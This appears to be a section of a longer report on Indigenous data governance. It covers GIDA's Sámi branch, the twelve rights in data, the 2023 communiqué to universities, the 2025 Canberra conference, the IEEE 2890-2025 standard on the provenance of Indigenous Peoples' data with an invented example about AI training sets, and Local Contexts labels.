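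A Sámi branch, GIDA-Sápmi, followed in June 2021. Sápmi is the Sámi homeland, which spans northern Norway, Sweden, Finland and part of Russia. The branch's members came from universities, archives and museums or similar institutions in the three Nordic countries. GIDA-Sápmi's *Sámi Research Data Governance* lists adapting CARE to the Nordic Sámi context as its first objective. The branch officially launched at a conference in Tromsø in January 2023.

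The Sámi researchers involved have wanted more than an adapted global text. According to Siri, Gaup and colleagues (2026), in *Indigenous Data Governance*, speakers on panels at the first cross-national Sámi Science Week in 2025 called for governance principles and protocols specific to the Sámi. They also discussed using Sámi AI to revive languages and build health tools that suit Sámi culture, and worried about misuse of data that the Sámi do not control. One set of Sámi principles on ownership and data access already existed, so the harder task may be getting institutions in several states to apply the same rules.

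By mid-2025 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance listed members from New Zealand, Australia, Canada, Finland, Norway, Mexico, Sweden, Tonga, Samoa and the United States. It noted that the Samoan membership, and possibly the Tongan, came from the diaspora in New Zealand. Canada, which had not been represented at Oñati, was now on the list, but Colombia no longer was. The list included no country in Africa or Asia, although GIDA's recommended resources included an Asian framework on Indigenous knowledge and data sovereignty. Because the list gives countries rather than organisations, it does not show whether Canada's First Nations Information Governance Centre is formally a member, but GIDA names the centre among the national bodies it connects.

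### The twelve rights in data

GIDA's next major text was a list of rights. Hudson, Carroll and colleagues (2023) explain in *Indigenous Peoples' Rights in Data* that principles can guide decisions and inform law, but nobody can enforce them. A statement of rights might give legislators something to recognise in Indigenous Peoples' own codes or in national law.

Hudson is the first of the paper's sixteen authors. He wrote the first draft from work that all of them had developed, Carroll and Robyn Rowe integrated the comments, and Hudson finalised it with Rogena Sterling. A working group led by the Collaboratory drew up the rights, reviewing the literature and existing practice and then circulating descriptions through GIDA's networks. The Udall Center dates the release of the rights to spring 2023. GIDA must have posted a version earlier, because Clark, Cormack and colleagues cited a 2022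 version in a statement to universities in December 2022.

The paper divides the rights into two groups. "Data for governance" covers a people's own access to and use of data, and "governance of data" covers how that people looks after data and influences what others do with them.

| Group | Right | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Data for governance | Self-determination | Organising and controlling data around a collective identity |
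| | Reclaim | Recovering, keeping and preserving data that reflect a people's identity, culture and relationships |
| | Possess | Jurisdiction over how data move and how others query them |
| | Use | Timely access to data for one's own purposes, including commercial ones |
| | Consent | Collective agreement, after full disclosure of risks, to all or part of a project |
| | Refuse | Saying no to particular uses, and withdrawing earlier permission |
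| Governance of data | Govern | Leading or sharing in decisions about protocols and access |
| | Define | Deciding how data represent a people's ways of life, including who is a member |
| | Privacy | Protecting collective identities and interests, if necessary by omitting or erasing data |
| | Know | Tracking where data are, how others use them and who has had access |
| | Association | Recognition of provenance, and terms of attribution |
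| | Benefit | A fair share of what others gain from the data and from anything derived from them |

The right to refuse goes furthest beyond CARE. One reading of CARE allows a museum to consult a tribe and then overrule it. A museum that accepted the right to refuse could not do this, and would also have to stop using the tribe's data if the tribe later withdrew its consent. Withdrawal is much harder once other researchers have copied the data or published results from them, and Hudson and colleagues do not discuss how it would work then.

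The right to privacy addresses the workshop's third conclusion. In the research on gout in Tairāwhiti, a tribe could ask the researchers to leave its name out of a published finding even if every patient had consented. Archivists and scientists may object to the stronger remedy, erasure, because it could destroy evidence that others need to check a result. Hudson and colleagues consider erasure appropriate at times to maintain a community's dignity, but they give no criteria for deciding when.

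They also bring back possession, which OCAP had included and CARE had left out. Their version does not require a people to hold the data physically. A tribe could leave its records on a university's server and still have jurisdiction over them through a governance agreement. They still leave out ownership, which CARE had also dropped. Hudson and colleagues think that intellectual property law leads people to treat data as property, when relationships and control matter more. Hudson took a similar position in his 2016 talk.

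Some of the twelve rights can conflict. For instance, both individuals and collectives have the right to use data, so a tribe member who wants to share her own genome could invoke that right while her tribe invokes another. According to the paper, different rights "will always be balanced against each other". This leaves open the question of individual and collective consent, as Hudson did in his 2020 interview. The right to define does at least require a people to take account of different voices within its community.

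### Who would have to honour the rights

Hudson and colleagues hold data users responsible for knowing that the rights exist and accommodating them, even when a community lacks the staff or money to exercise them. Data users include researchers, universities, companies and government agencies. This is sensible because the communities with the least capacity are also the least able to find out who holds their data.

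The authors expect organisations to adopt the list much as they would a consumer code. An organisation would consider which rights it can recognise in a given case, and communities could ask how it puts them into practice. The organisation could start by acknowledging a community's contribution, then move on to attribution, authorship, access and finally authority over decisions. Some journals, for example, already require articles with Indigenous content to have Indigenous authors.

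The comparison with a consumer code fits poorly with the word "rights". Carroll told the Udall Center that the rights exist even where no law recognises them. If so, an organisation should not be free to choose among them. Hudson and colleagues concede that nobody can meet all twelve in every context, but argue that at least one can be recognised in any context. A university could therefore offer attribution, refuse everything else and claim some progress. Hudson and colleagues were probably being realistic about what institutions would accept, but in practice this makes the list more like a set of principles than rights.

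The list becomes enforceable only when a body with legal power adopts it or an institution signs a contract that includes it. Tribal law is one route. *Indigenous Peoples and research*, an analysis of tribal rules in the United States, describes laws and policies that require researchers to recognise a people's authority over its data on and beyond its lands. The most notable examples come from peoples with explicit legal status, so this route is less open to those without it. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2025) has since produced a study of Indigenous Peoples' right to data, which cites a presentation by Kukutai. The mechanism advises the UN Human Rights Council and cannot bind states, but its study gives the claim to this right more weight than researchers could give it alone.

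### The 2023 communiqué to universities

GIDA aimed its next statement at universities, where most of its leading members worked. Universities hold Indigenous data ranging from historical records to the datasets behind new AI systems. In *Indigenous Data Governance and Universities Communiqué*, Prehn, Taitingfong and colleagues (2023) accuse universities of failing to uphold Indigenous data sovereignty, which leaves them open to claims of complicity in colonisation. Hudson is sixth of the eight authors, followed by Kukutai and Carroll. Jacob Prehn, the first author, probably led the writing.

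The communiqué came out of a GIDA summit that year and makes eight requests, which the Native Nations Institute published in *Global Indigenous Data Alliance (GIDA) Indigenous Data Governance & Universities Communiqué*. Universities should:

- uphold the principles of data sovereignty and governance as the peoples concerned define them;
- recognise any data concerning Indigenous Peoples as Indigenous data;
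- identify the Indigenous data that they or their research partners hold;
- introduce or strengthen policies that secure Indigenous Peoples' governance of their data, and access to them;
- support Indigenous leaders in assessing digital research infrastructure and controlling governance;
- train administrators, academics, other staff and students;
- build specific governance mechanisms into data management plans;
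- pay for Indigenous Peoples to govern their data on their own terms.

The request to identify existing holdings may matter most, since a people can't exercise its right to know, refuse or reclaim if the university doesn't know what it holds. Meeting this request would also be expensive, because universities keep such material in libraries, laboratories, medical schools and the files of individual researchers, and the definition of Indigenous data covers environmental records as well as personal ones. The requests set no deadline, level of funding or form of reporting, so it would be hard to show that a university that endorsed all eight had failed to meet them.

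The idea also had origins outside GIDA. Ngā Pae o te Māramatanga, New Zealand's Māori research centre, presents the communiqué as a successor to the December 2022 statement by Clark, Cormack and colleagues, which came from the centre's international research conference. Kukutai contributed to both. Maui Hudson is not listed as a contributor to the earlier statement, but Petera Hudson, also of Whakatōhea, is.

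### The 2025 conference in Canberra

The Global Indigenous Data Sovereignty Conference met in Canberra from 1 to 3 April 2025, ten years after the workshop there that had led to Te Mana Raraunga. Maiam nayri Wingara hosted it with Yardhura Walani, a centre for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander wellbeing research at the Australian National University. More than 280 Indigenous people attended the first two days, which were closed to others. Attendance passed 400 on the third day, when government agencies and non-Indigenous people could join (Brennan, 2025, *Community are leading the way on protecting Indigenous data sovereignty*), compared with eighteen at the Oñati meeting.

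The conference also included participants from outside universities. The Métis Nation of Ontario, which represents Métis people in that province, took part and came away with the message that Indigenous Peoples must be active participants in research, according to its *MNO Advocates for Indigenous Data Sovereignty at Global Conference*.

The hosts wanted to move from principles to practice. Ray Lovett, who had been at Oñati, told Brennan that communities had done so but states had not made much progress in ten years. Communities were taking back data from governments, building their own infrastructure and using AI to revive languages. Some were developing measures of spirituality and of people's connection to their land, which official statistics rarely cover. Australia had still not implemented UNDRIP, so the weakness the Oñati participants had identified in 2019 remained.

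Walter was more positive in July 2026, when she wrote in the Productivity Commission's *Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander perspectives on data* of a "structural shift" in Australian policy. Her examples include a 2024 framework that instructs federal departments on Indigenous data and a recommendation that year for a Bureau of Indigenous Data. Both came before the conference, so it did not lead to them. As instructions and recommendations, they are also compatible with Lovett's complaint that states had changed little in practice. Walter also warned that outsiders were trying to co-opt or rewrite the movement's principles, and that Indigenous data were going into predictive models and automated decisions largely without Indigenous input.

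It is unclear whether the conference's organisers have published the communiqué on its resolutions that they promised in a notice from the Global Indigenous Data Alliance (GIDA). The conference was supposed to end with the communiqué, but GIDA still listed it as forthcoming when it issued "CARE Directs Us Home" later in 2025, and Walter does not mention it in her 2026 article. Hudson's part in the conference is also unclear, as neither Brennan nor Walter mentions him.

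## The IEEE standard on the provenance of Indigenous Peoples' data

The right to know, one of the twelve rights GIDA lists, depends on records of provenance. IEEE 2890-2025, a 25-page standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), describes how to keep such records for Indigenous Peoples' data. The IEEE is a professional body that maintains more than 1,000 active technical standards. Carroll chaired the group that wrote the standard. Hudson helped consult Indigenous people on the draft and later helped present the result.

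IEEE lists the document as an active standard, but it belongs to a weaker class called recommended practices. Ordinary IEEE standards use "shall" to state requirements that a product must meet to conform, while recommended practices use "should" to describe the procedure IEEE prefers. Neither is legally binding, so a museum that ignores IEEE 2890-2025 faces no penalty. There also appears to be no scheme for certifying that datasets follow it, although OCAP has one for projects.

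The document could still become binding if a funder made it a condition of a grant or a tribe wrote it into a research agreement. In Baker's *U of A expert leads process to codify the first global standard* (2025), Carroll says she expects it to give institutions and governments "scaffolding" for later policies.

### Five years of drafting

IEEE approved the project on 3 June 2020, according to its official record, *IEEE Recommended Practice for Provenance of Indigenous Peoples' Data* (IEEE, 2025). In July, Carroll forwarded the IEEE Standards Association's *Call for Participation* (2020) to CODATA's mailing list, and the working group first met on 28 July.

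The project's stated scope changed during drafting. In 2020, the document was to give a controlled vocabulary (a fixed list of permitted terms) and "rules" for recording provenance, for use in machine learning, AI, biodiversity and genomics. In the published scope, IEEE refers to a "process" instead of rules, and mentions neither a controlled vocabulary nor any particular industry. The document therefore covers more kinds of data than the founders first described, but two databases that follow it may be less uniform than the founders had hoped.

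The Native Nations Institute's *U of A, NYU and Harvard experts lead process* (2025) lists the working group's officers. Jane Anderson of New York University was vice chair. Camille Callison, a Tahltan Nation member and university librarian in British Columbia, chaired the Indigenous caucus. Randall Akee, who had hosted the 2017 meeting at UCLA and now directs a Harvard project on Indigenous governance, was secretary and led the subgroup on scope and purpose. The working group belonged to IEEE's Society on Social Implications of Technology, although Herrera Carbajal's news report for ICT places it inside the American data sovereignty network.

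Normally only IEEE members can comment on a draft, but the working group also opened this one to Indigenous people and organisations outside IEEE, through two webinars that GIDA ran in 2023. The first, on 25 April, was at 5 a.m. New Zealand time. The second, on 28 June, was at 10 a.m., which probably made it easier for people in the Pacific to attend. According to GIDA's *IEEE Provenance*, Indigenous registrants and people working for Indigenous communities received the draft and a feedback form. GIDA collected names and affiliations to check that each respondent was Indigenous or an authorised representative, and to see which regions it had not reached. It planned to give IEEE only totals by country.

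There appears to be no public summary of the comments or of what the group changed in response. A formal draft followed in November 2024 (IEEE Standards Association, 2024). IEEE's board approved the document on 10 September 2025, and IEEE published it on 14 November.

Hudson's first documented involvement was in the consultation, where the Native Nations Institute's *GIDA IEEE Recommended Practice for the Provenance of Indigenous Peoples' Data* (2023) lists him as a host of the April webinar with Carroll, Anderson and Callison. He also spoke at the public webinar on the finished standard on 18 February 2026. He may well have belonged to the working group, since his three co-hosts were all officers, but the announcements of the standard don't name him as an officer, and neither webinar shows what he wrote. He had also worked on provenance elsewhere. *Data Ownership & Indigenous Sovereignty*,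 a webinar page from the American information standards body NISO, lists a policy brief by Anderson, Hudson and two others on adding provenance metadata to genetic sequence data.

### What a provenance record contains

The first step is to decide which data need a record. Nakogee, Nakogee and Doctor quote the standard's definition in *Rethinking Privacy Through Indigenous Data Sovereignty*, their slides for a 2026 privacy symposium. It is close to the networks' own broad definition, but it also mentions physical specimens and the "more than humans" with which Indigenous Peoples have relations, such as plants, animals and waters. The definition applies regardless of who produced the data, which rules out the narrower meaning that some participants at the 2016 Auckland summit preferred.

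Carroll says provenance should show where data came from, how they have moved and how they may have changed. IEEE adds that the record should connect data to people and place, help others identify the data in the long term and, where appropriate, support sharing benefits later. It should also contain information that helps Indigenous Peoples take part in decisions about current and future uses. A useful record would therefore need at least to name the people, place and source, list each later transfer or alteration, and give a way to reach whoever can speak for the people.

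*A Capability Maturity Model for Urban Dataset Meta-data* (2024), an earlier scheme for city data, shows how such fields can look in a database. It has a yes-or-no field for whether a dataset contains Indigenous data, another for the Indigenous rights holder, and a third for the community's location. The rights holder is the party who manages access, and can be a non-Indigenous steward. Software can search these fields more reliably than a paragraph of acknowledgements. The fields do not cover the data's later history, which a record under the IEEE standard should include.

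The IEEE document is also meant to cover when, where and how to disclose provenance, and what limits there may be on recognising it. Disclosure needs care because a detailed record can reveal sensitive information, such as the location of a burial ground.

### An invented example

Suppose a tribe lets a university survey its coastal waters. The dataset contains water temperatures, shellfish counts, and the locations of harvesting sites that tribal divers pointed out. The tribe agrees to ecological research but wants the university to ask again before any commercial use.

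At this stage the record lists the tribe, the waters, the dates, the divers' contribution, the tribal office that agreed, and its terms. Without this record, the file might name only the university and the lead scientist. The record can't prove that the office had authority to agree for the whole tribe, or settle the dispute if a neighbouring tribe claims the same waters.

The university then copies the dataset into a public repository. Staff blur the harvesting locations, convert the file to another format and add both changes to the record. A scientist who finds the copy ten years later can see that the locations are approximate, where the original is and whom to ask about it. But if the repository's software has no field for the tribe's terms, staff may put them in a separate text file that few users open. IEEE wants provenance fields to work across different databases partly to avoid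 this kind of loss. Even with the right fields, only access controls could stop someone from downloading the table without the record.

An AI company later copies the repository into a training set with millions of other files. If the company keeps the record attached, its staff can find the tribe's data, see that commercial use needs permission, and either ask or leave the data out. The tribe could also learn that its data is in the training set, if the company disclosed this. If the company discards the record, the record can't prevent the training. It also helps much less after training. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers using the whole set, so the company usually can't trace an answer back to the shellfish counts, and deleting the file afterwards doesn't remove its effect on the model.

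A dispute over language data shows the same limit. The Algonquian Dictionaries Project has strict rules against unauthorised data mining and once demanded that AI repositories delete data taken from it improperly, according to *IKTRACE* (2026). A provenance record would help such a project prove where the data came from, but the project would still depend on the repositories to comply, or on a court to make them.

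### Data actors and what developers would have to do

The working group used the term "data actors" for everyone and everything that handles data, including people, organisations, devices, applications and systems. In the invented example, the university, the AI company and the program that copies the repository are all data actors. Carroll accepts that some data actors are now machines and algorithms, "but ultimately people are responsible". Baker describes the standard as the first to make the people in charge of AI systems responsible for how those systems look after Indigenous data, including whether they record provenance.

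A developer who followed the standard could not excuse a missing record by saying that a program had collected the data automatically. The developer would have to look for Indigenous data before training, keep existing records attached while filtering and merging files, and add these steps to the data's history. Somebody at the company would also have to answer when a tribe asked what data the company held. Developers would need much better inventories than a list of websites, though they would not need a new kind of AI.

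The hardest part would probably be identifying Indigenous data, because much of it has no record of its origin, like the Australian plant specimens in New York whose records omit the Aboriginal nation. A developer could preserve every record it received and still train on large amounts of Indigenous data without knowing it. The standard applies to historical collections as well as new data, so museums and repositories would have to fill many of these gaps first.

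It is also unclear which people are responsible when several organisations handle the same data. One might run the collecting program, another host the training set, a third train the model and a fourth sell a product based on it. Carroll's statement rules out blaming the machine, but it doesn't divide responsibility among the four organisations. The announcements of the standard name universities but no AI companies as partners, so developers may also feel little obligation to follow a voluntary standard they had no visible part in writing.

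An AI bot once recorded a webinar run by the standard's promoters, and the recording appeared on an AI podcast website without the consent of the organisers or participants. Under the standard's approach, whoever ran the bot was responsible, but the organisers responded by approving each registration for their February 2026 event by hand, as the Native Nations Institute's *The World's First Indigenous Data Standard* (2026) explains.

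### The labels and notices of Local Contexts

Local Contexts, which Anderson co-founded and Hudson has co-directed, offers one way to attach provenance to data. Communities use its labels to state where material comes from and which protocols and permissions apply. Institutions and researchers use its notices to flag Indigenous interests in material that does not yet have a label. The labels and notices have versions for traditional knowledge and for biological material, and are delivered online through the Local Contexts Hub. Hudson and Anderson presented the Hub at an RDA session that Carroll introduced.

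In the marine example, the repository could begin with a notice, and the tribe could later supply a label asking users to contact it before any commercial use. Ocean Networks Canada has been doing something similar. It is building the labels into its metadata and dataset systems so that communities can assert control over the ocean data it hosts, according to IASSIST's *Empowering Indigenous Communities in Data Governance Through Local Contexts* (2025), a conference abstract.

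Labels address a problem that Anderson saw while working for Indigenous organisations in Australia. Copyright law had made outsiders the owners of photographs, films and language recordings of Indigenous Peoples, and catalogues then recorded the copyright holder's name. A copyright holder can also release a recording under an open licence without asking the community. In *Guidance for Indigenous Collections and Indigenous Data*, Hudson, Anderson, Vanessa Smith and two colleagues try to align such licences with Indigenous data sovereignty. Local Contexts calls its labels and the Creative Commons licences complementary.

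That is true when the licence and the label are consistent. If the licence permits commercial use but the label is a request for consultation first, the licence probably carries more legal weight. An AI company could then comply with copyright law without consulting the tribe.

### Uptake and access in 2026

There is little evidence of adoption so far. The privacy symposium slides use the standard's definition, and *From FAIR to AI-FAIR Metadata-First Infrastructure for AI-Enabled Science* (2026), a November paper on preparing scientific data for AI, cites it. NISO lists it as a resource. This suggests that specialists know about the standard, but no repository or AI developer appears to have announced that they follow it. One year is a short time for institutions to change their databases, so the lack of adoption is not yet a failure. GIDA expected the standard to be the first of many, although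 IEEE lists no further project for the working group.

Scientific publishing may be an easier place to start. *Announcing the Guidelines for Indigenous Data Governance in Scholarly Publishing* (Giampoala, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) presented guidelines in May on Indigenous data in journals. Hudson was one of the project leaders, and Lydia Jennings, a soil scientist, led the work. According to the Udall Center's *New Guidelines Created for Publishing Indigenous Data*, she had found that a database might describe a sample as culturally significant to Native Americans without naming the nation, and credit only the researcher who collected it. More than 125 scholars, publishers, editors and metadata experts took part. The guidelines apply CARE rather than the IEEE standard, but journals that named the nation would create part of the record the standard calls for.

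Readers usually have to pay for IEEE standards. Carroll and Max Liboiron of Memorial University of Newfoundland used Canadian research funding to make this one free for at least its first year. In July 2026, Local Contexts' *First global standard on Indigenous Peoples' data* still offered a free download, while one reseller listed the standard at $60. The guaranteed year ended on 14 November 2026, and there appears to be no announcement about whether free access has continued. If it has ended, a tribal office would have to pay to read what the standard says others should record about its data.
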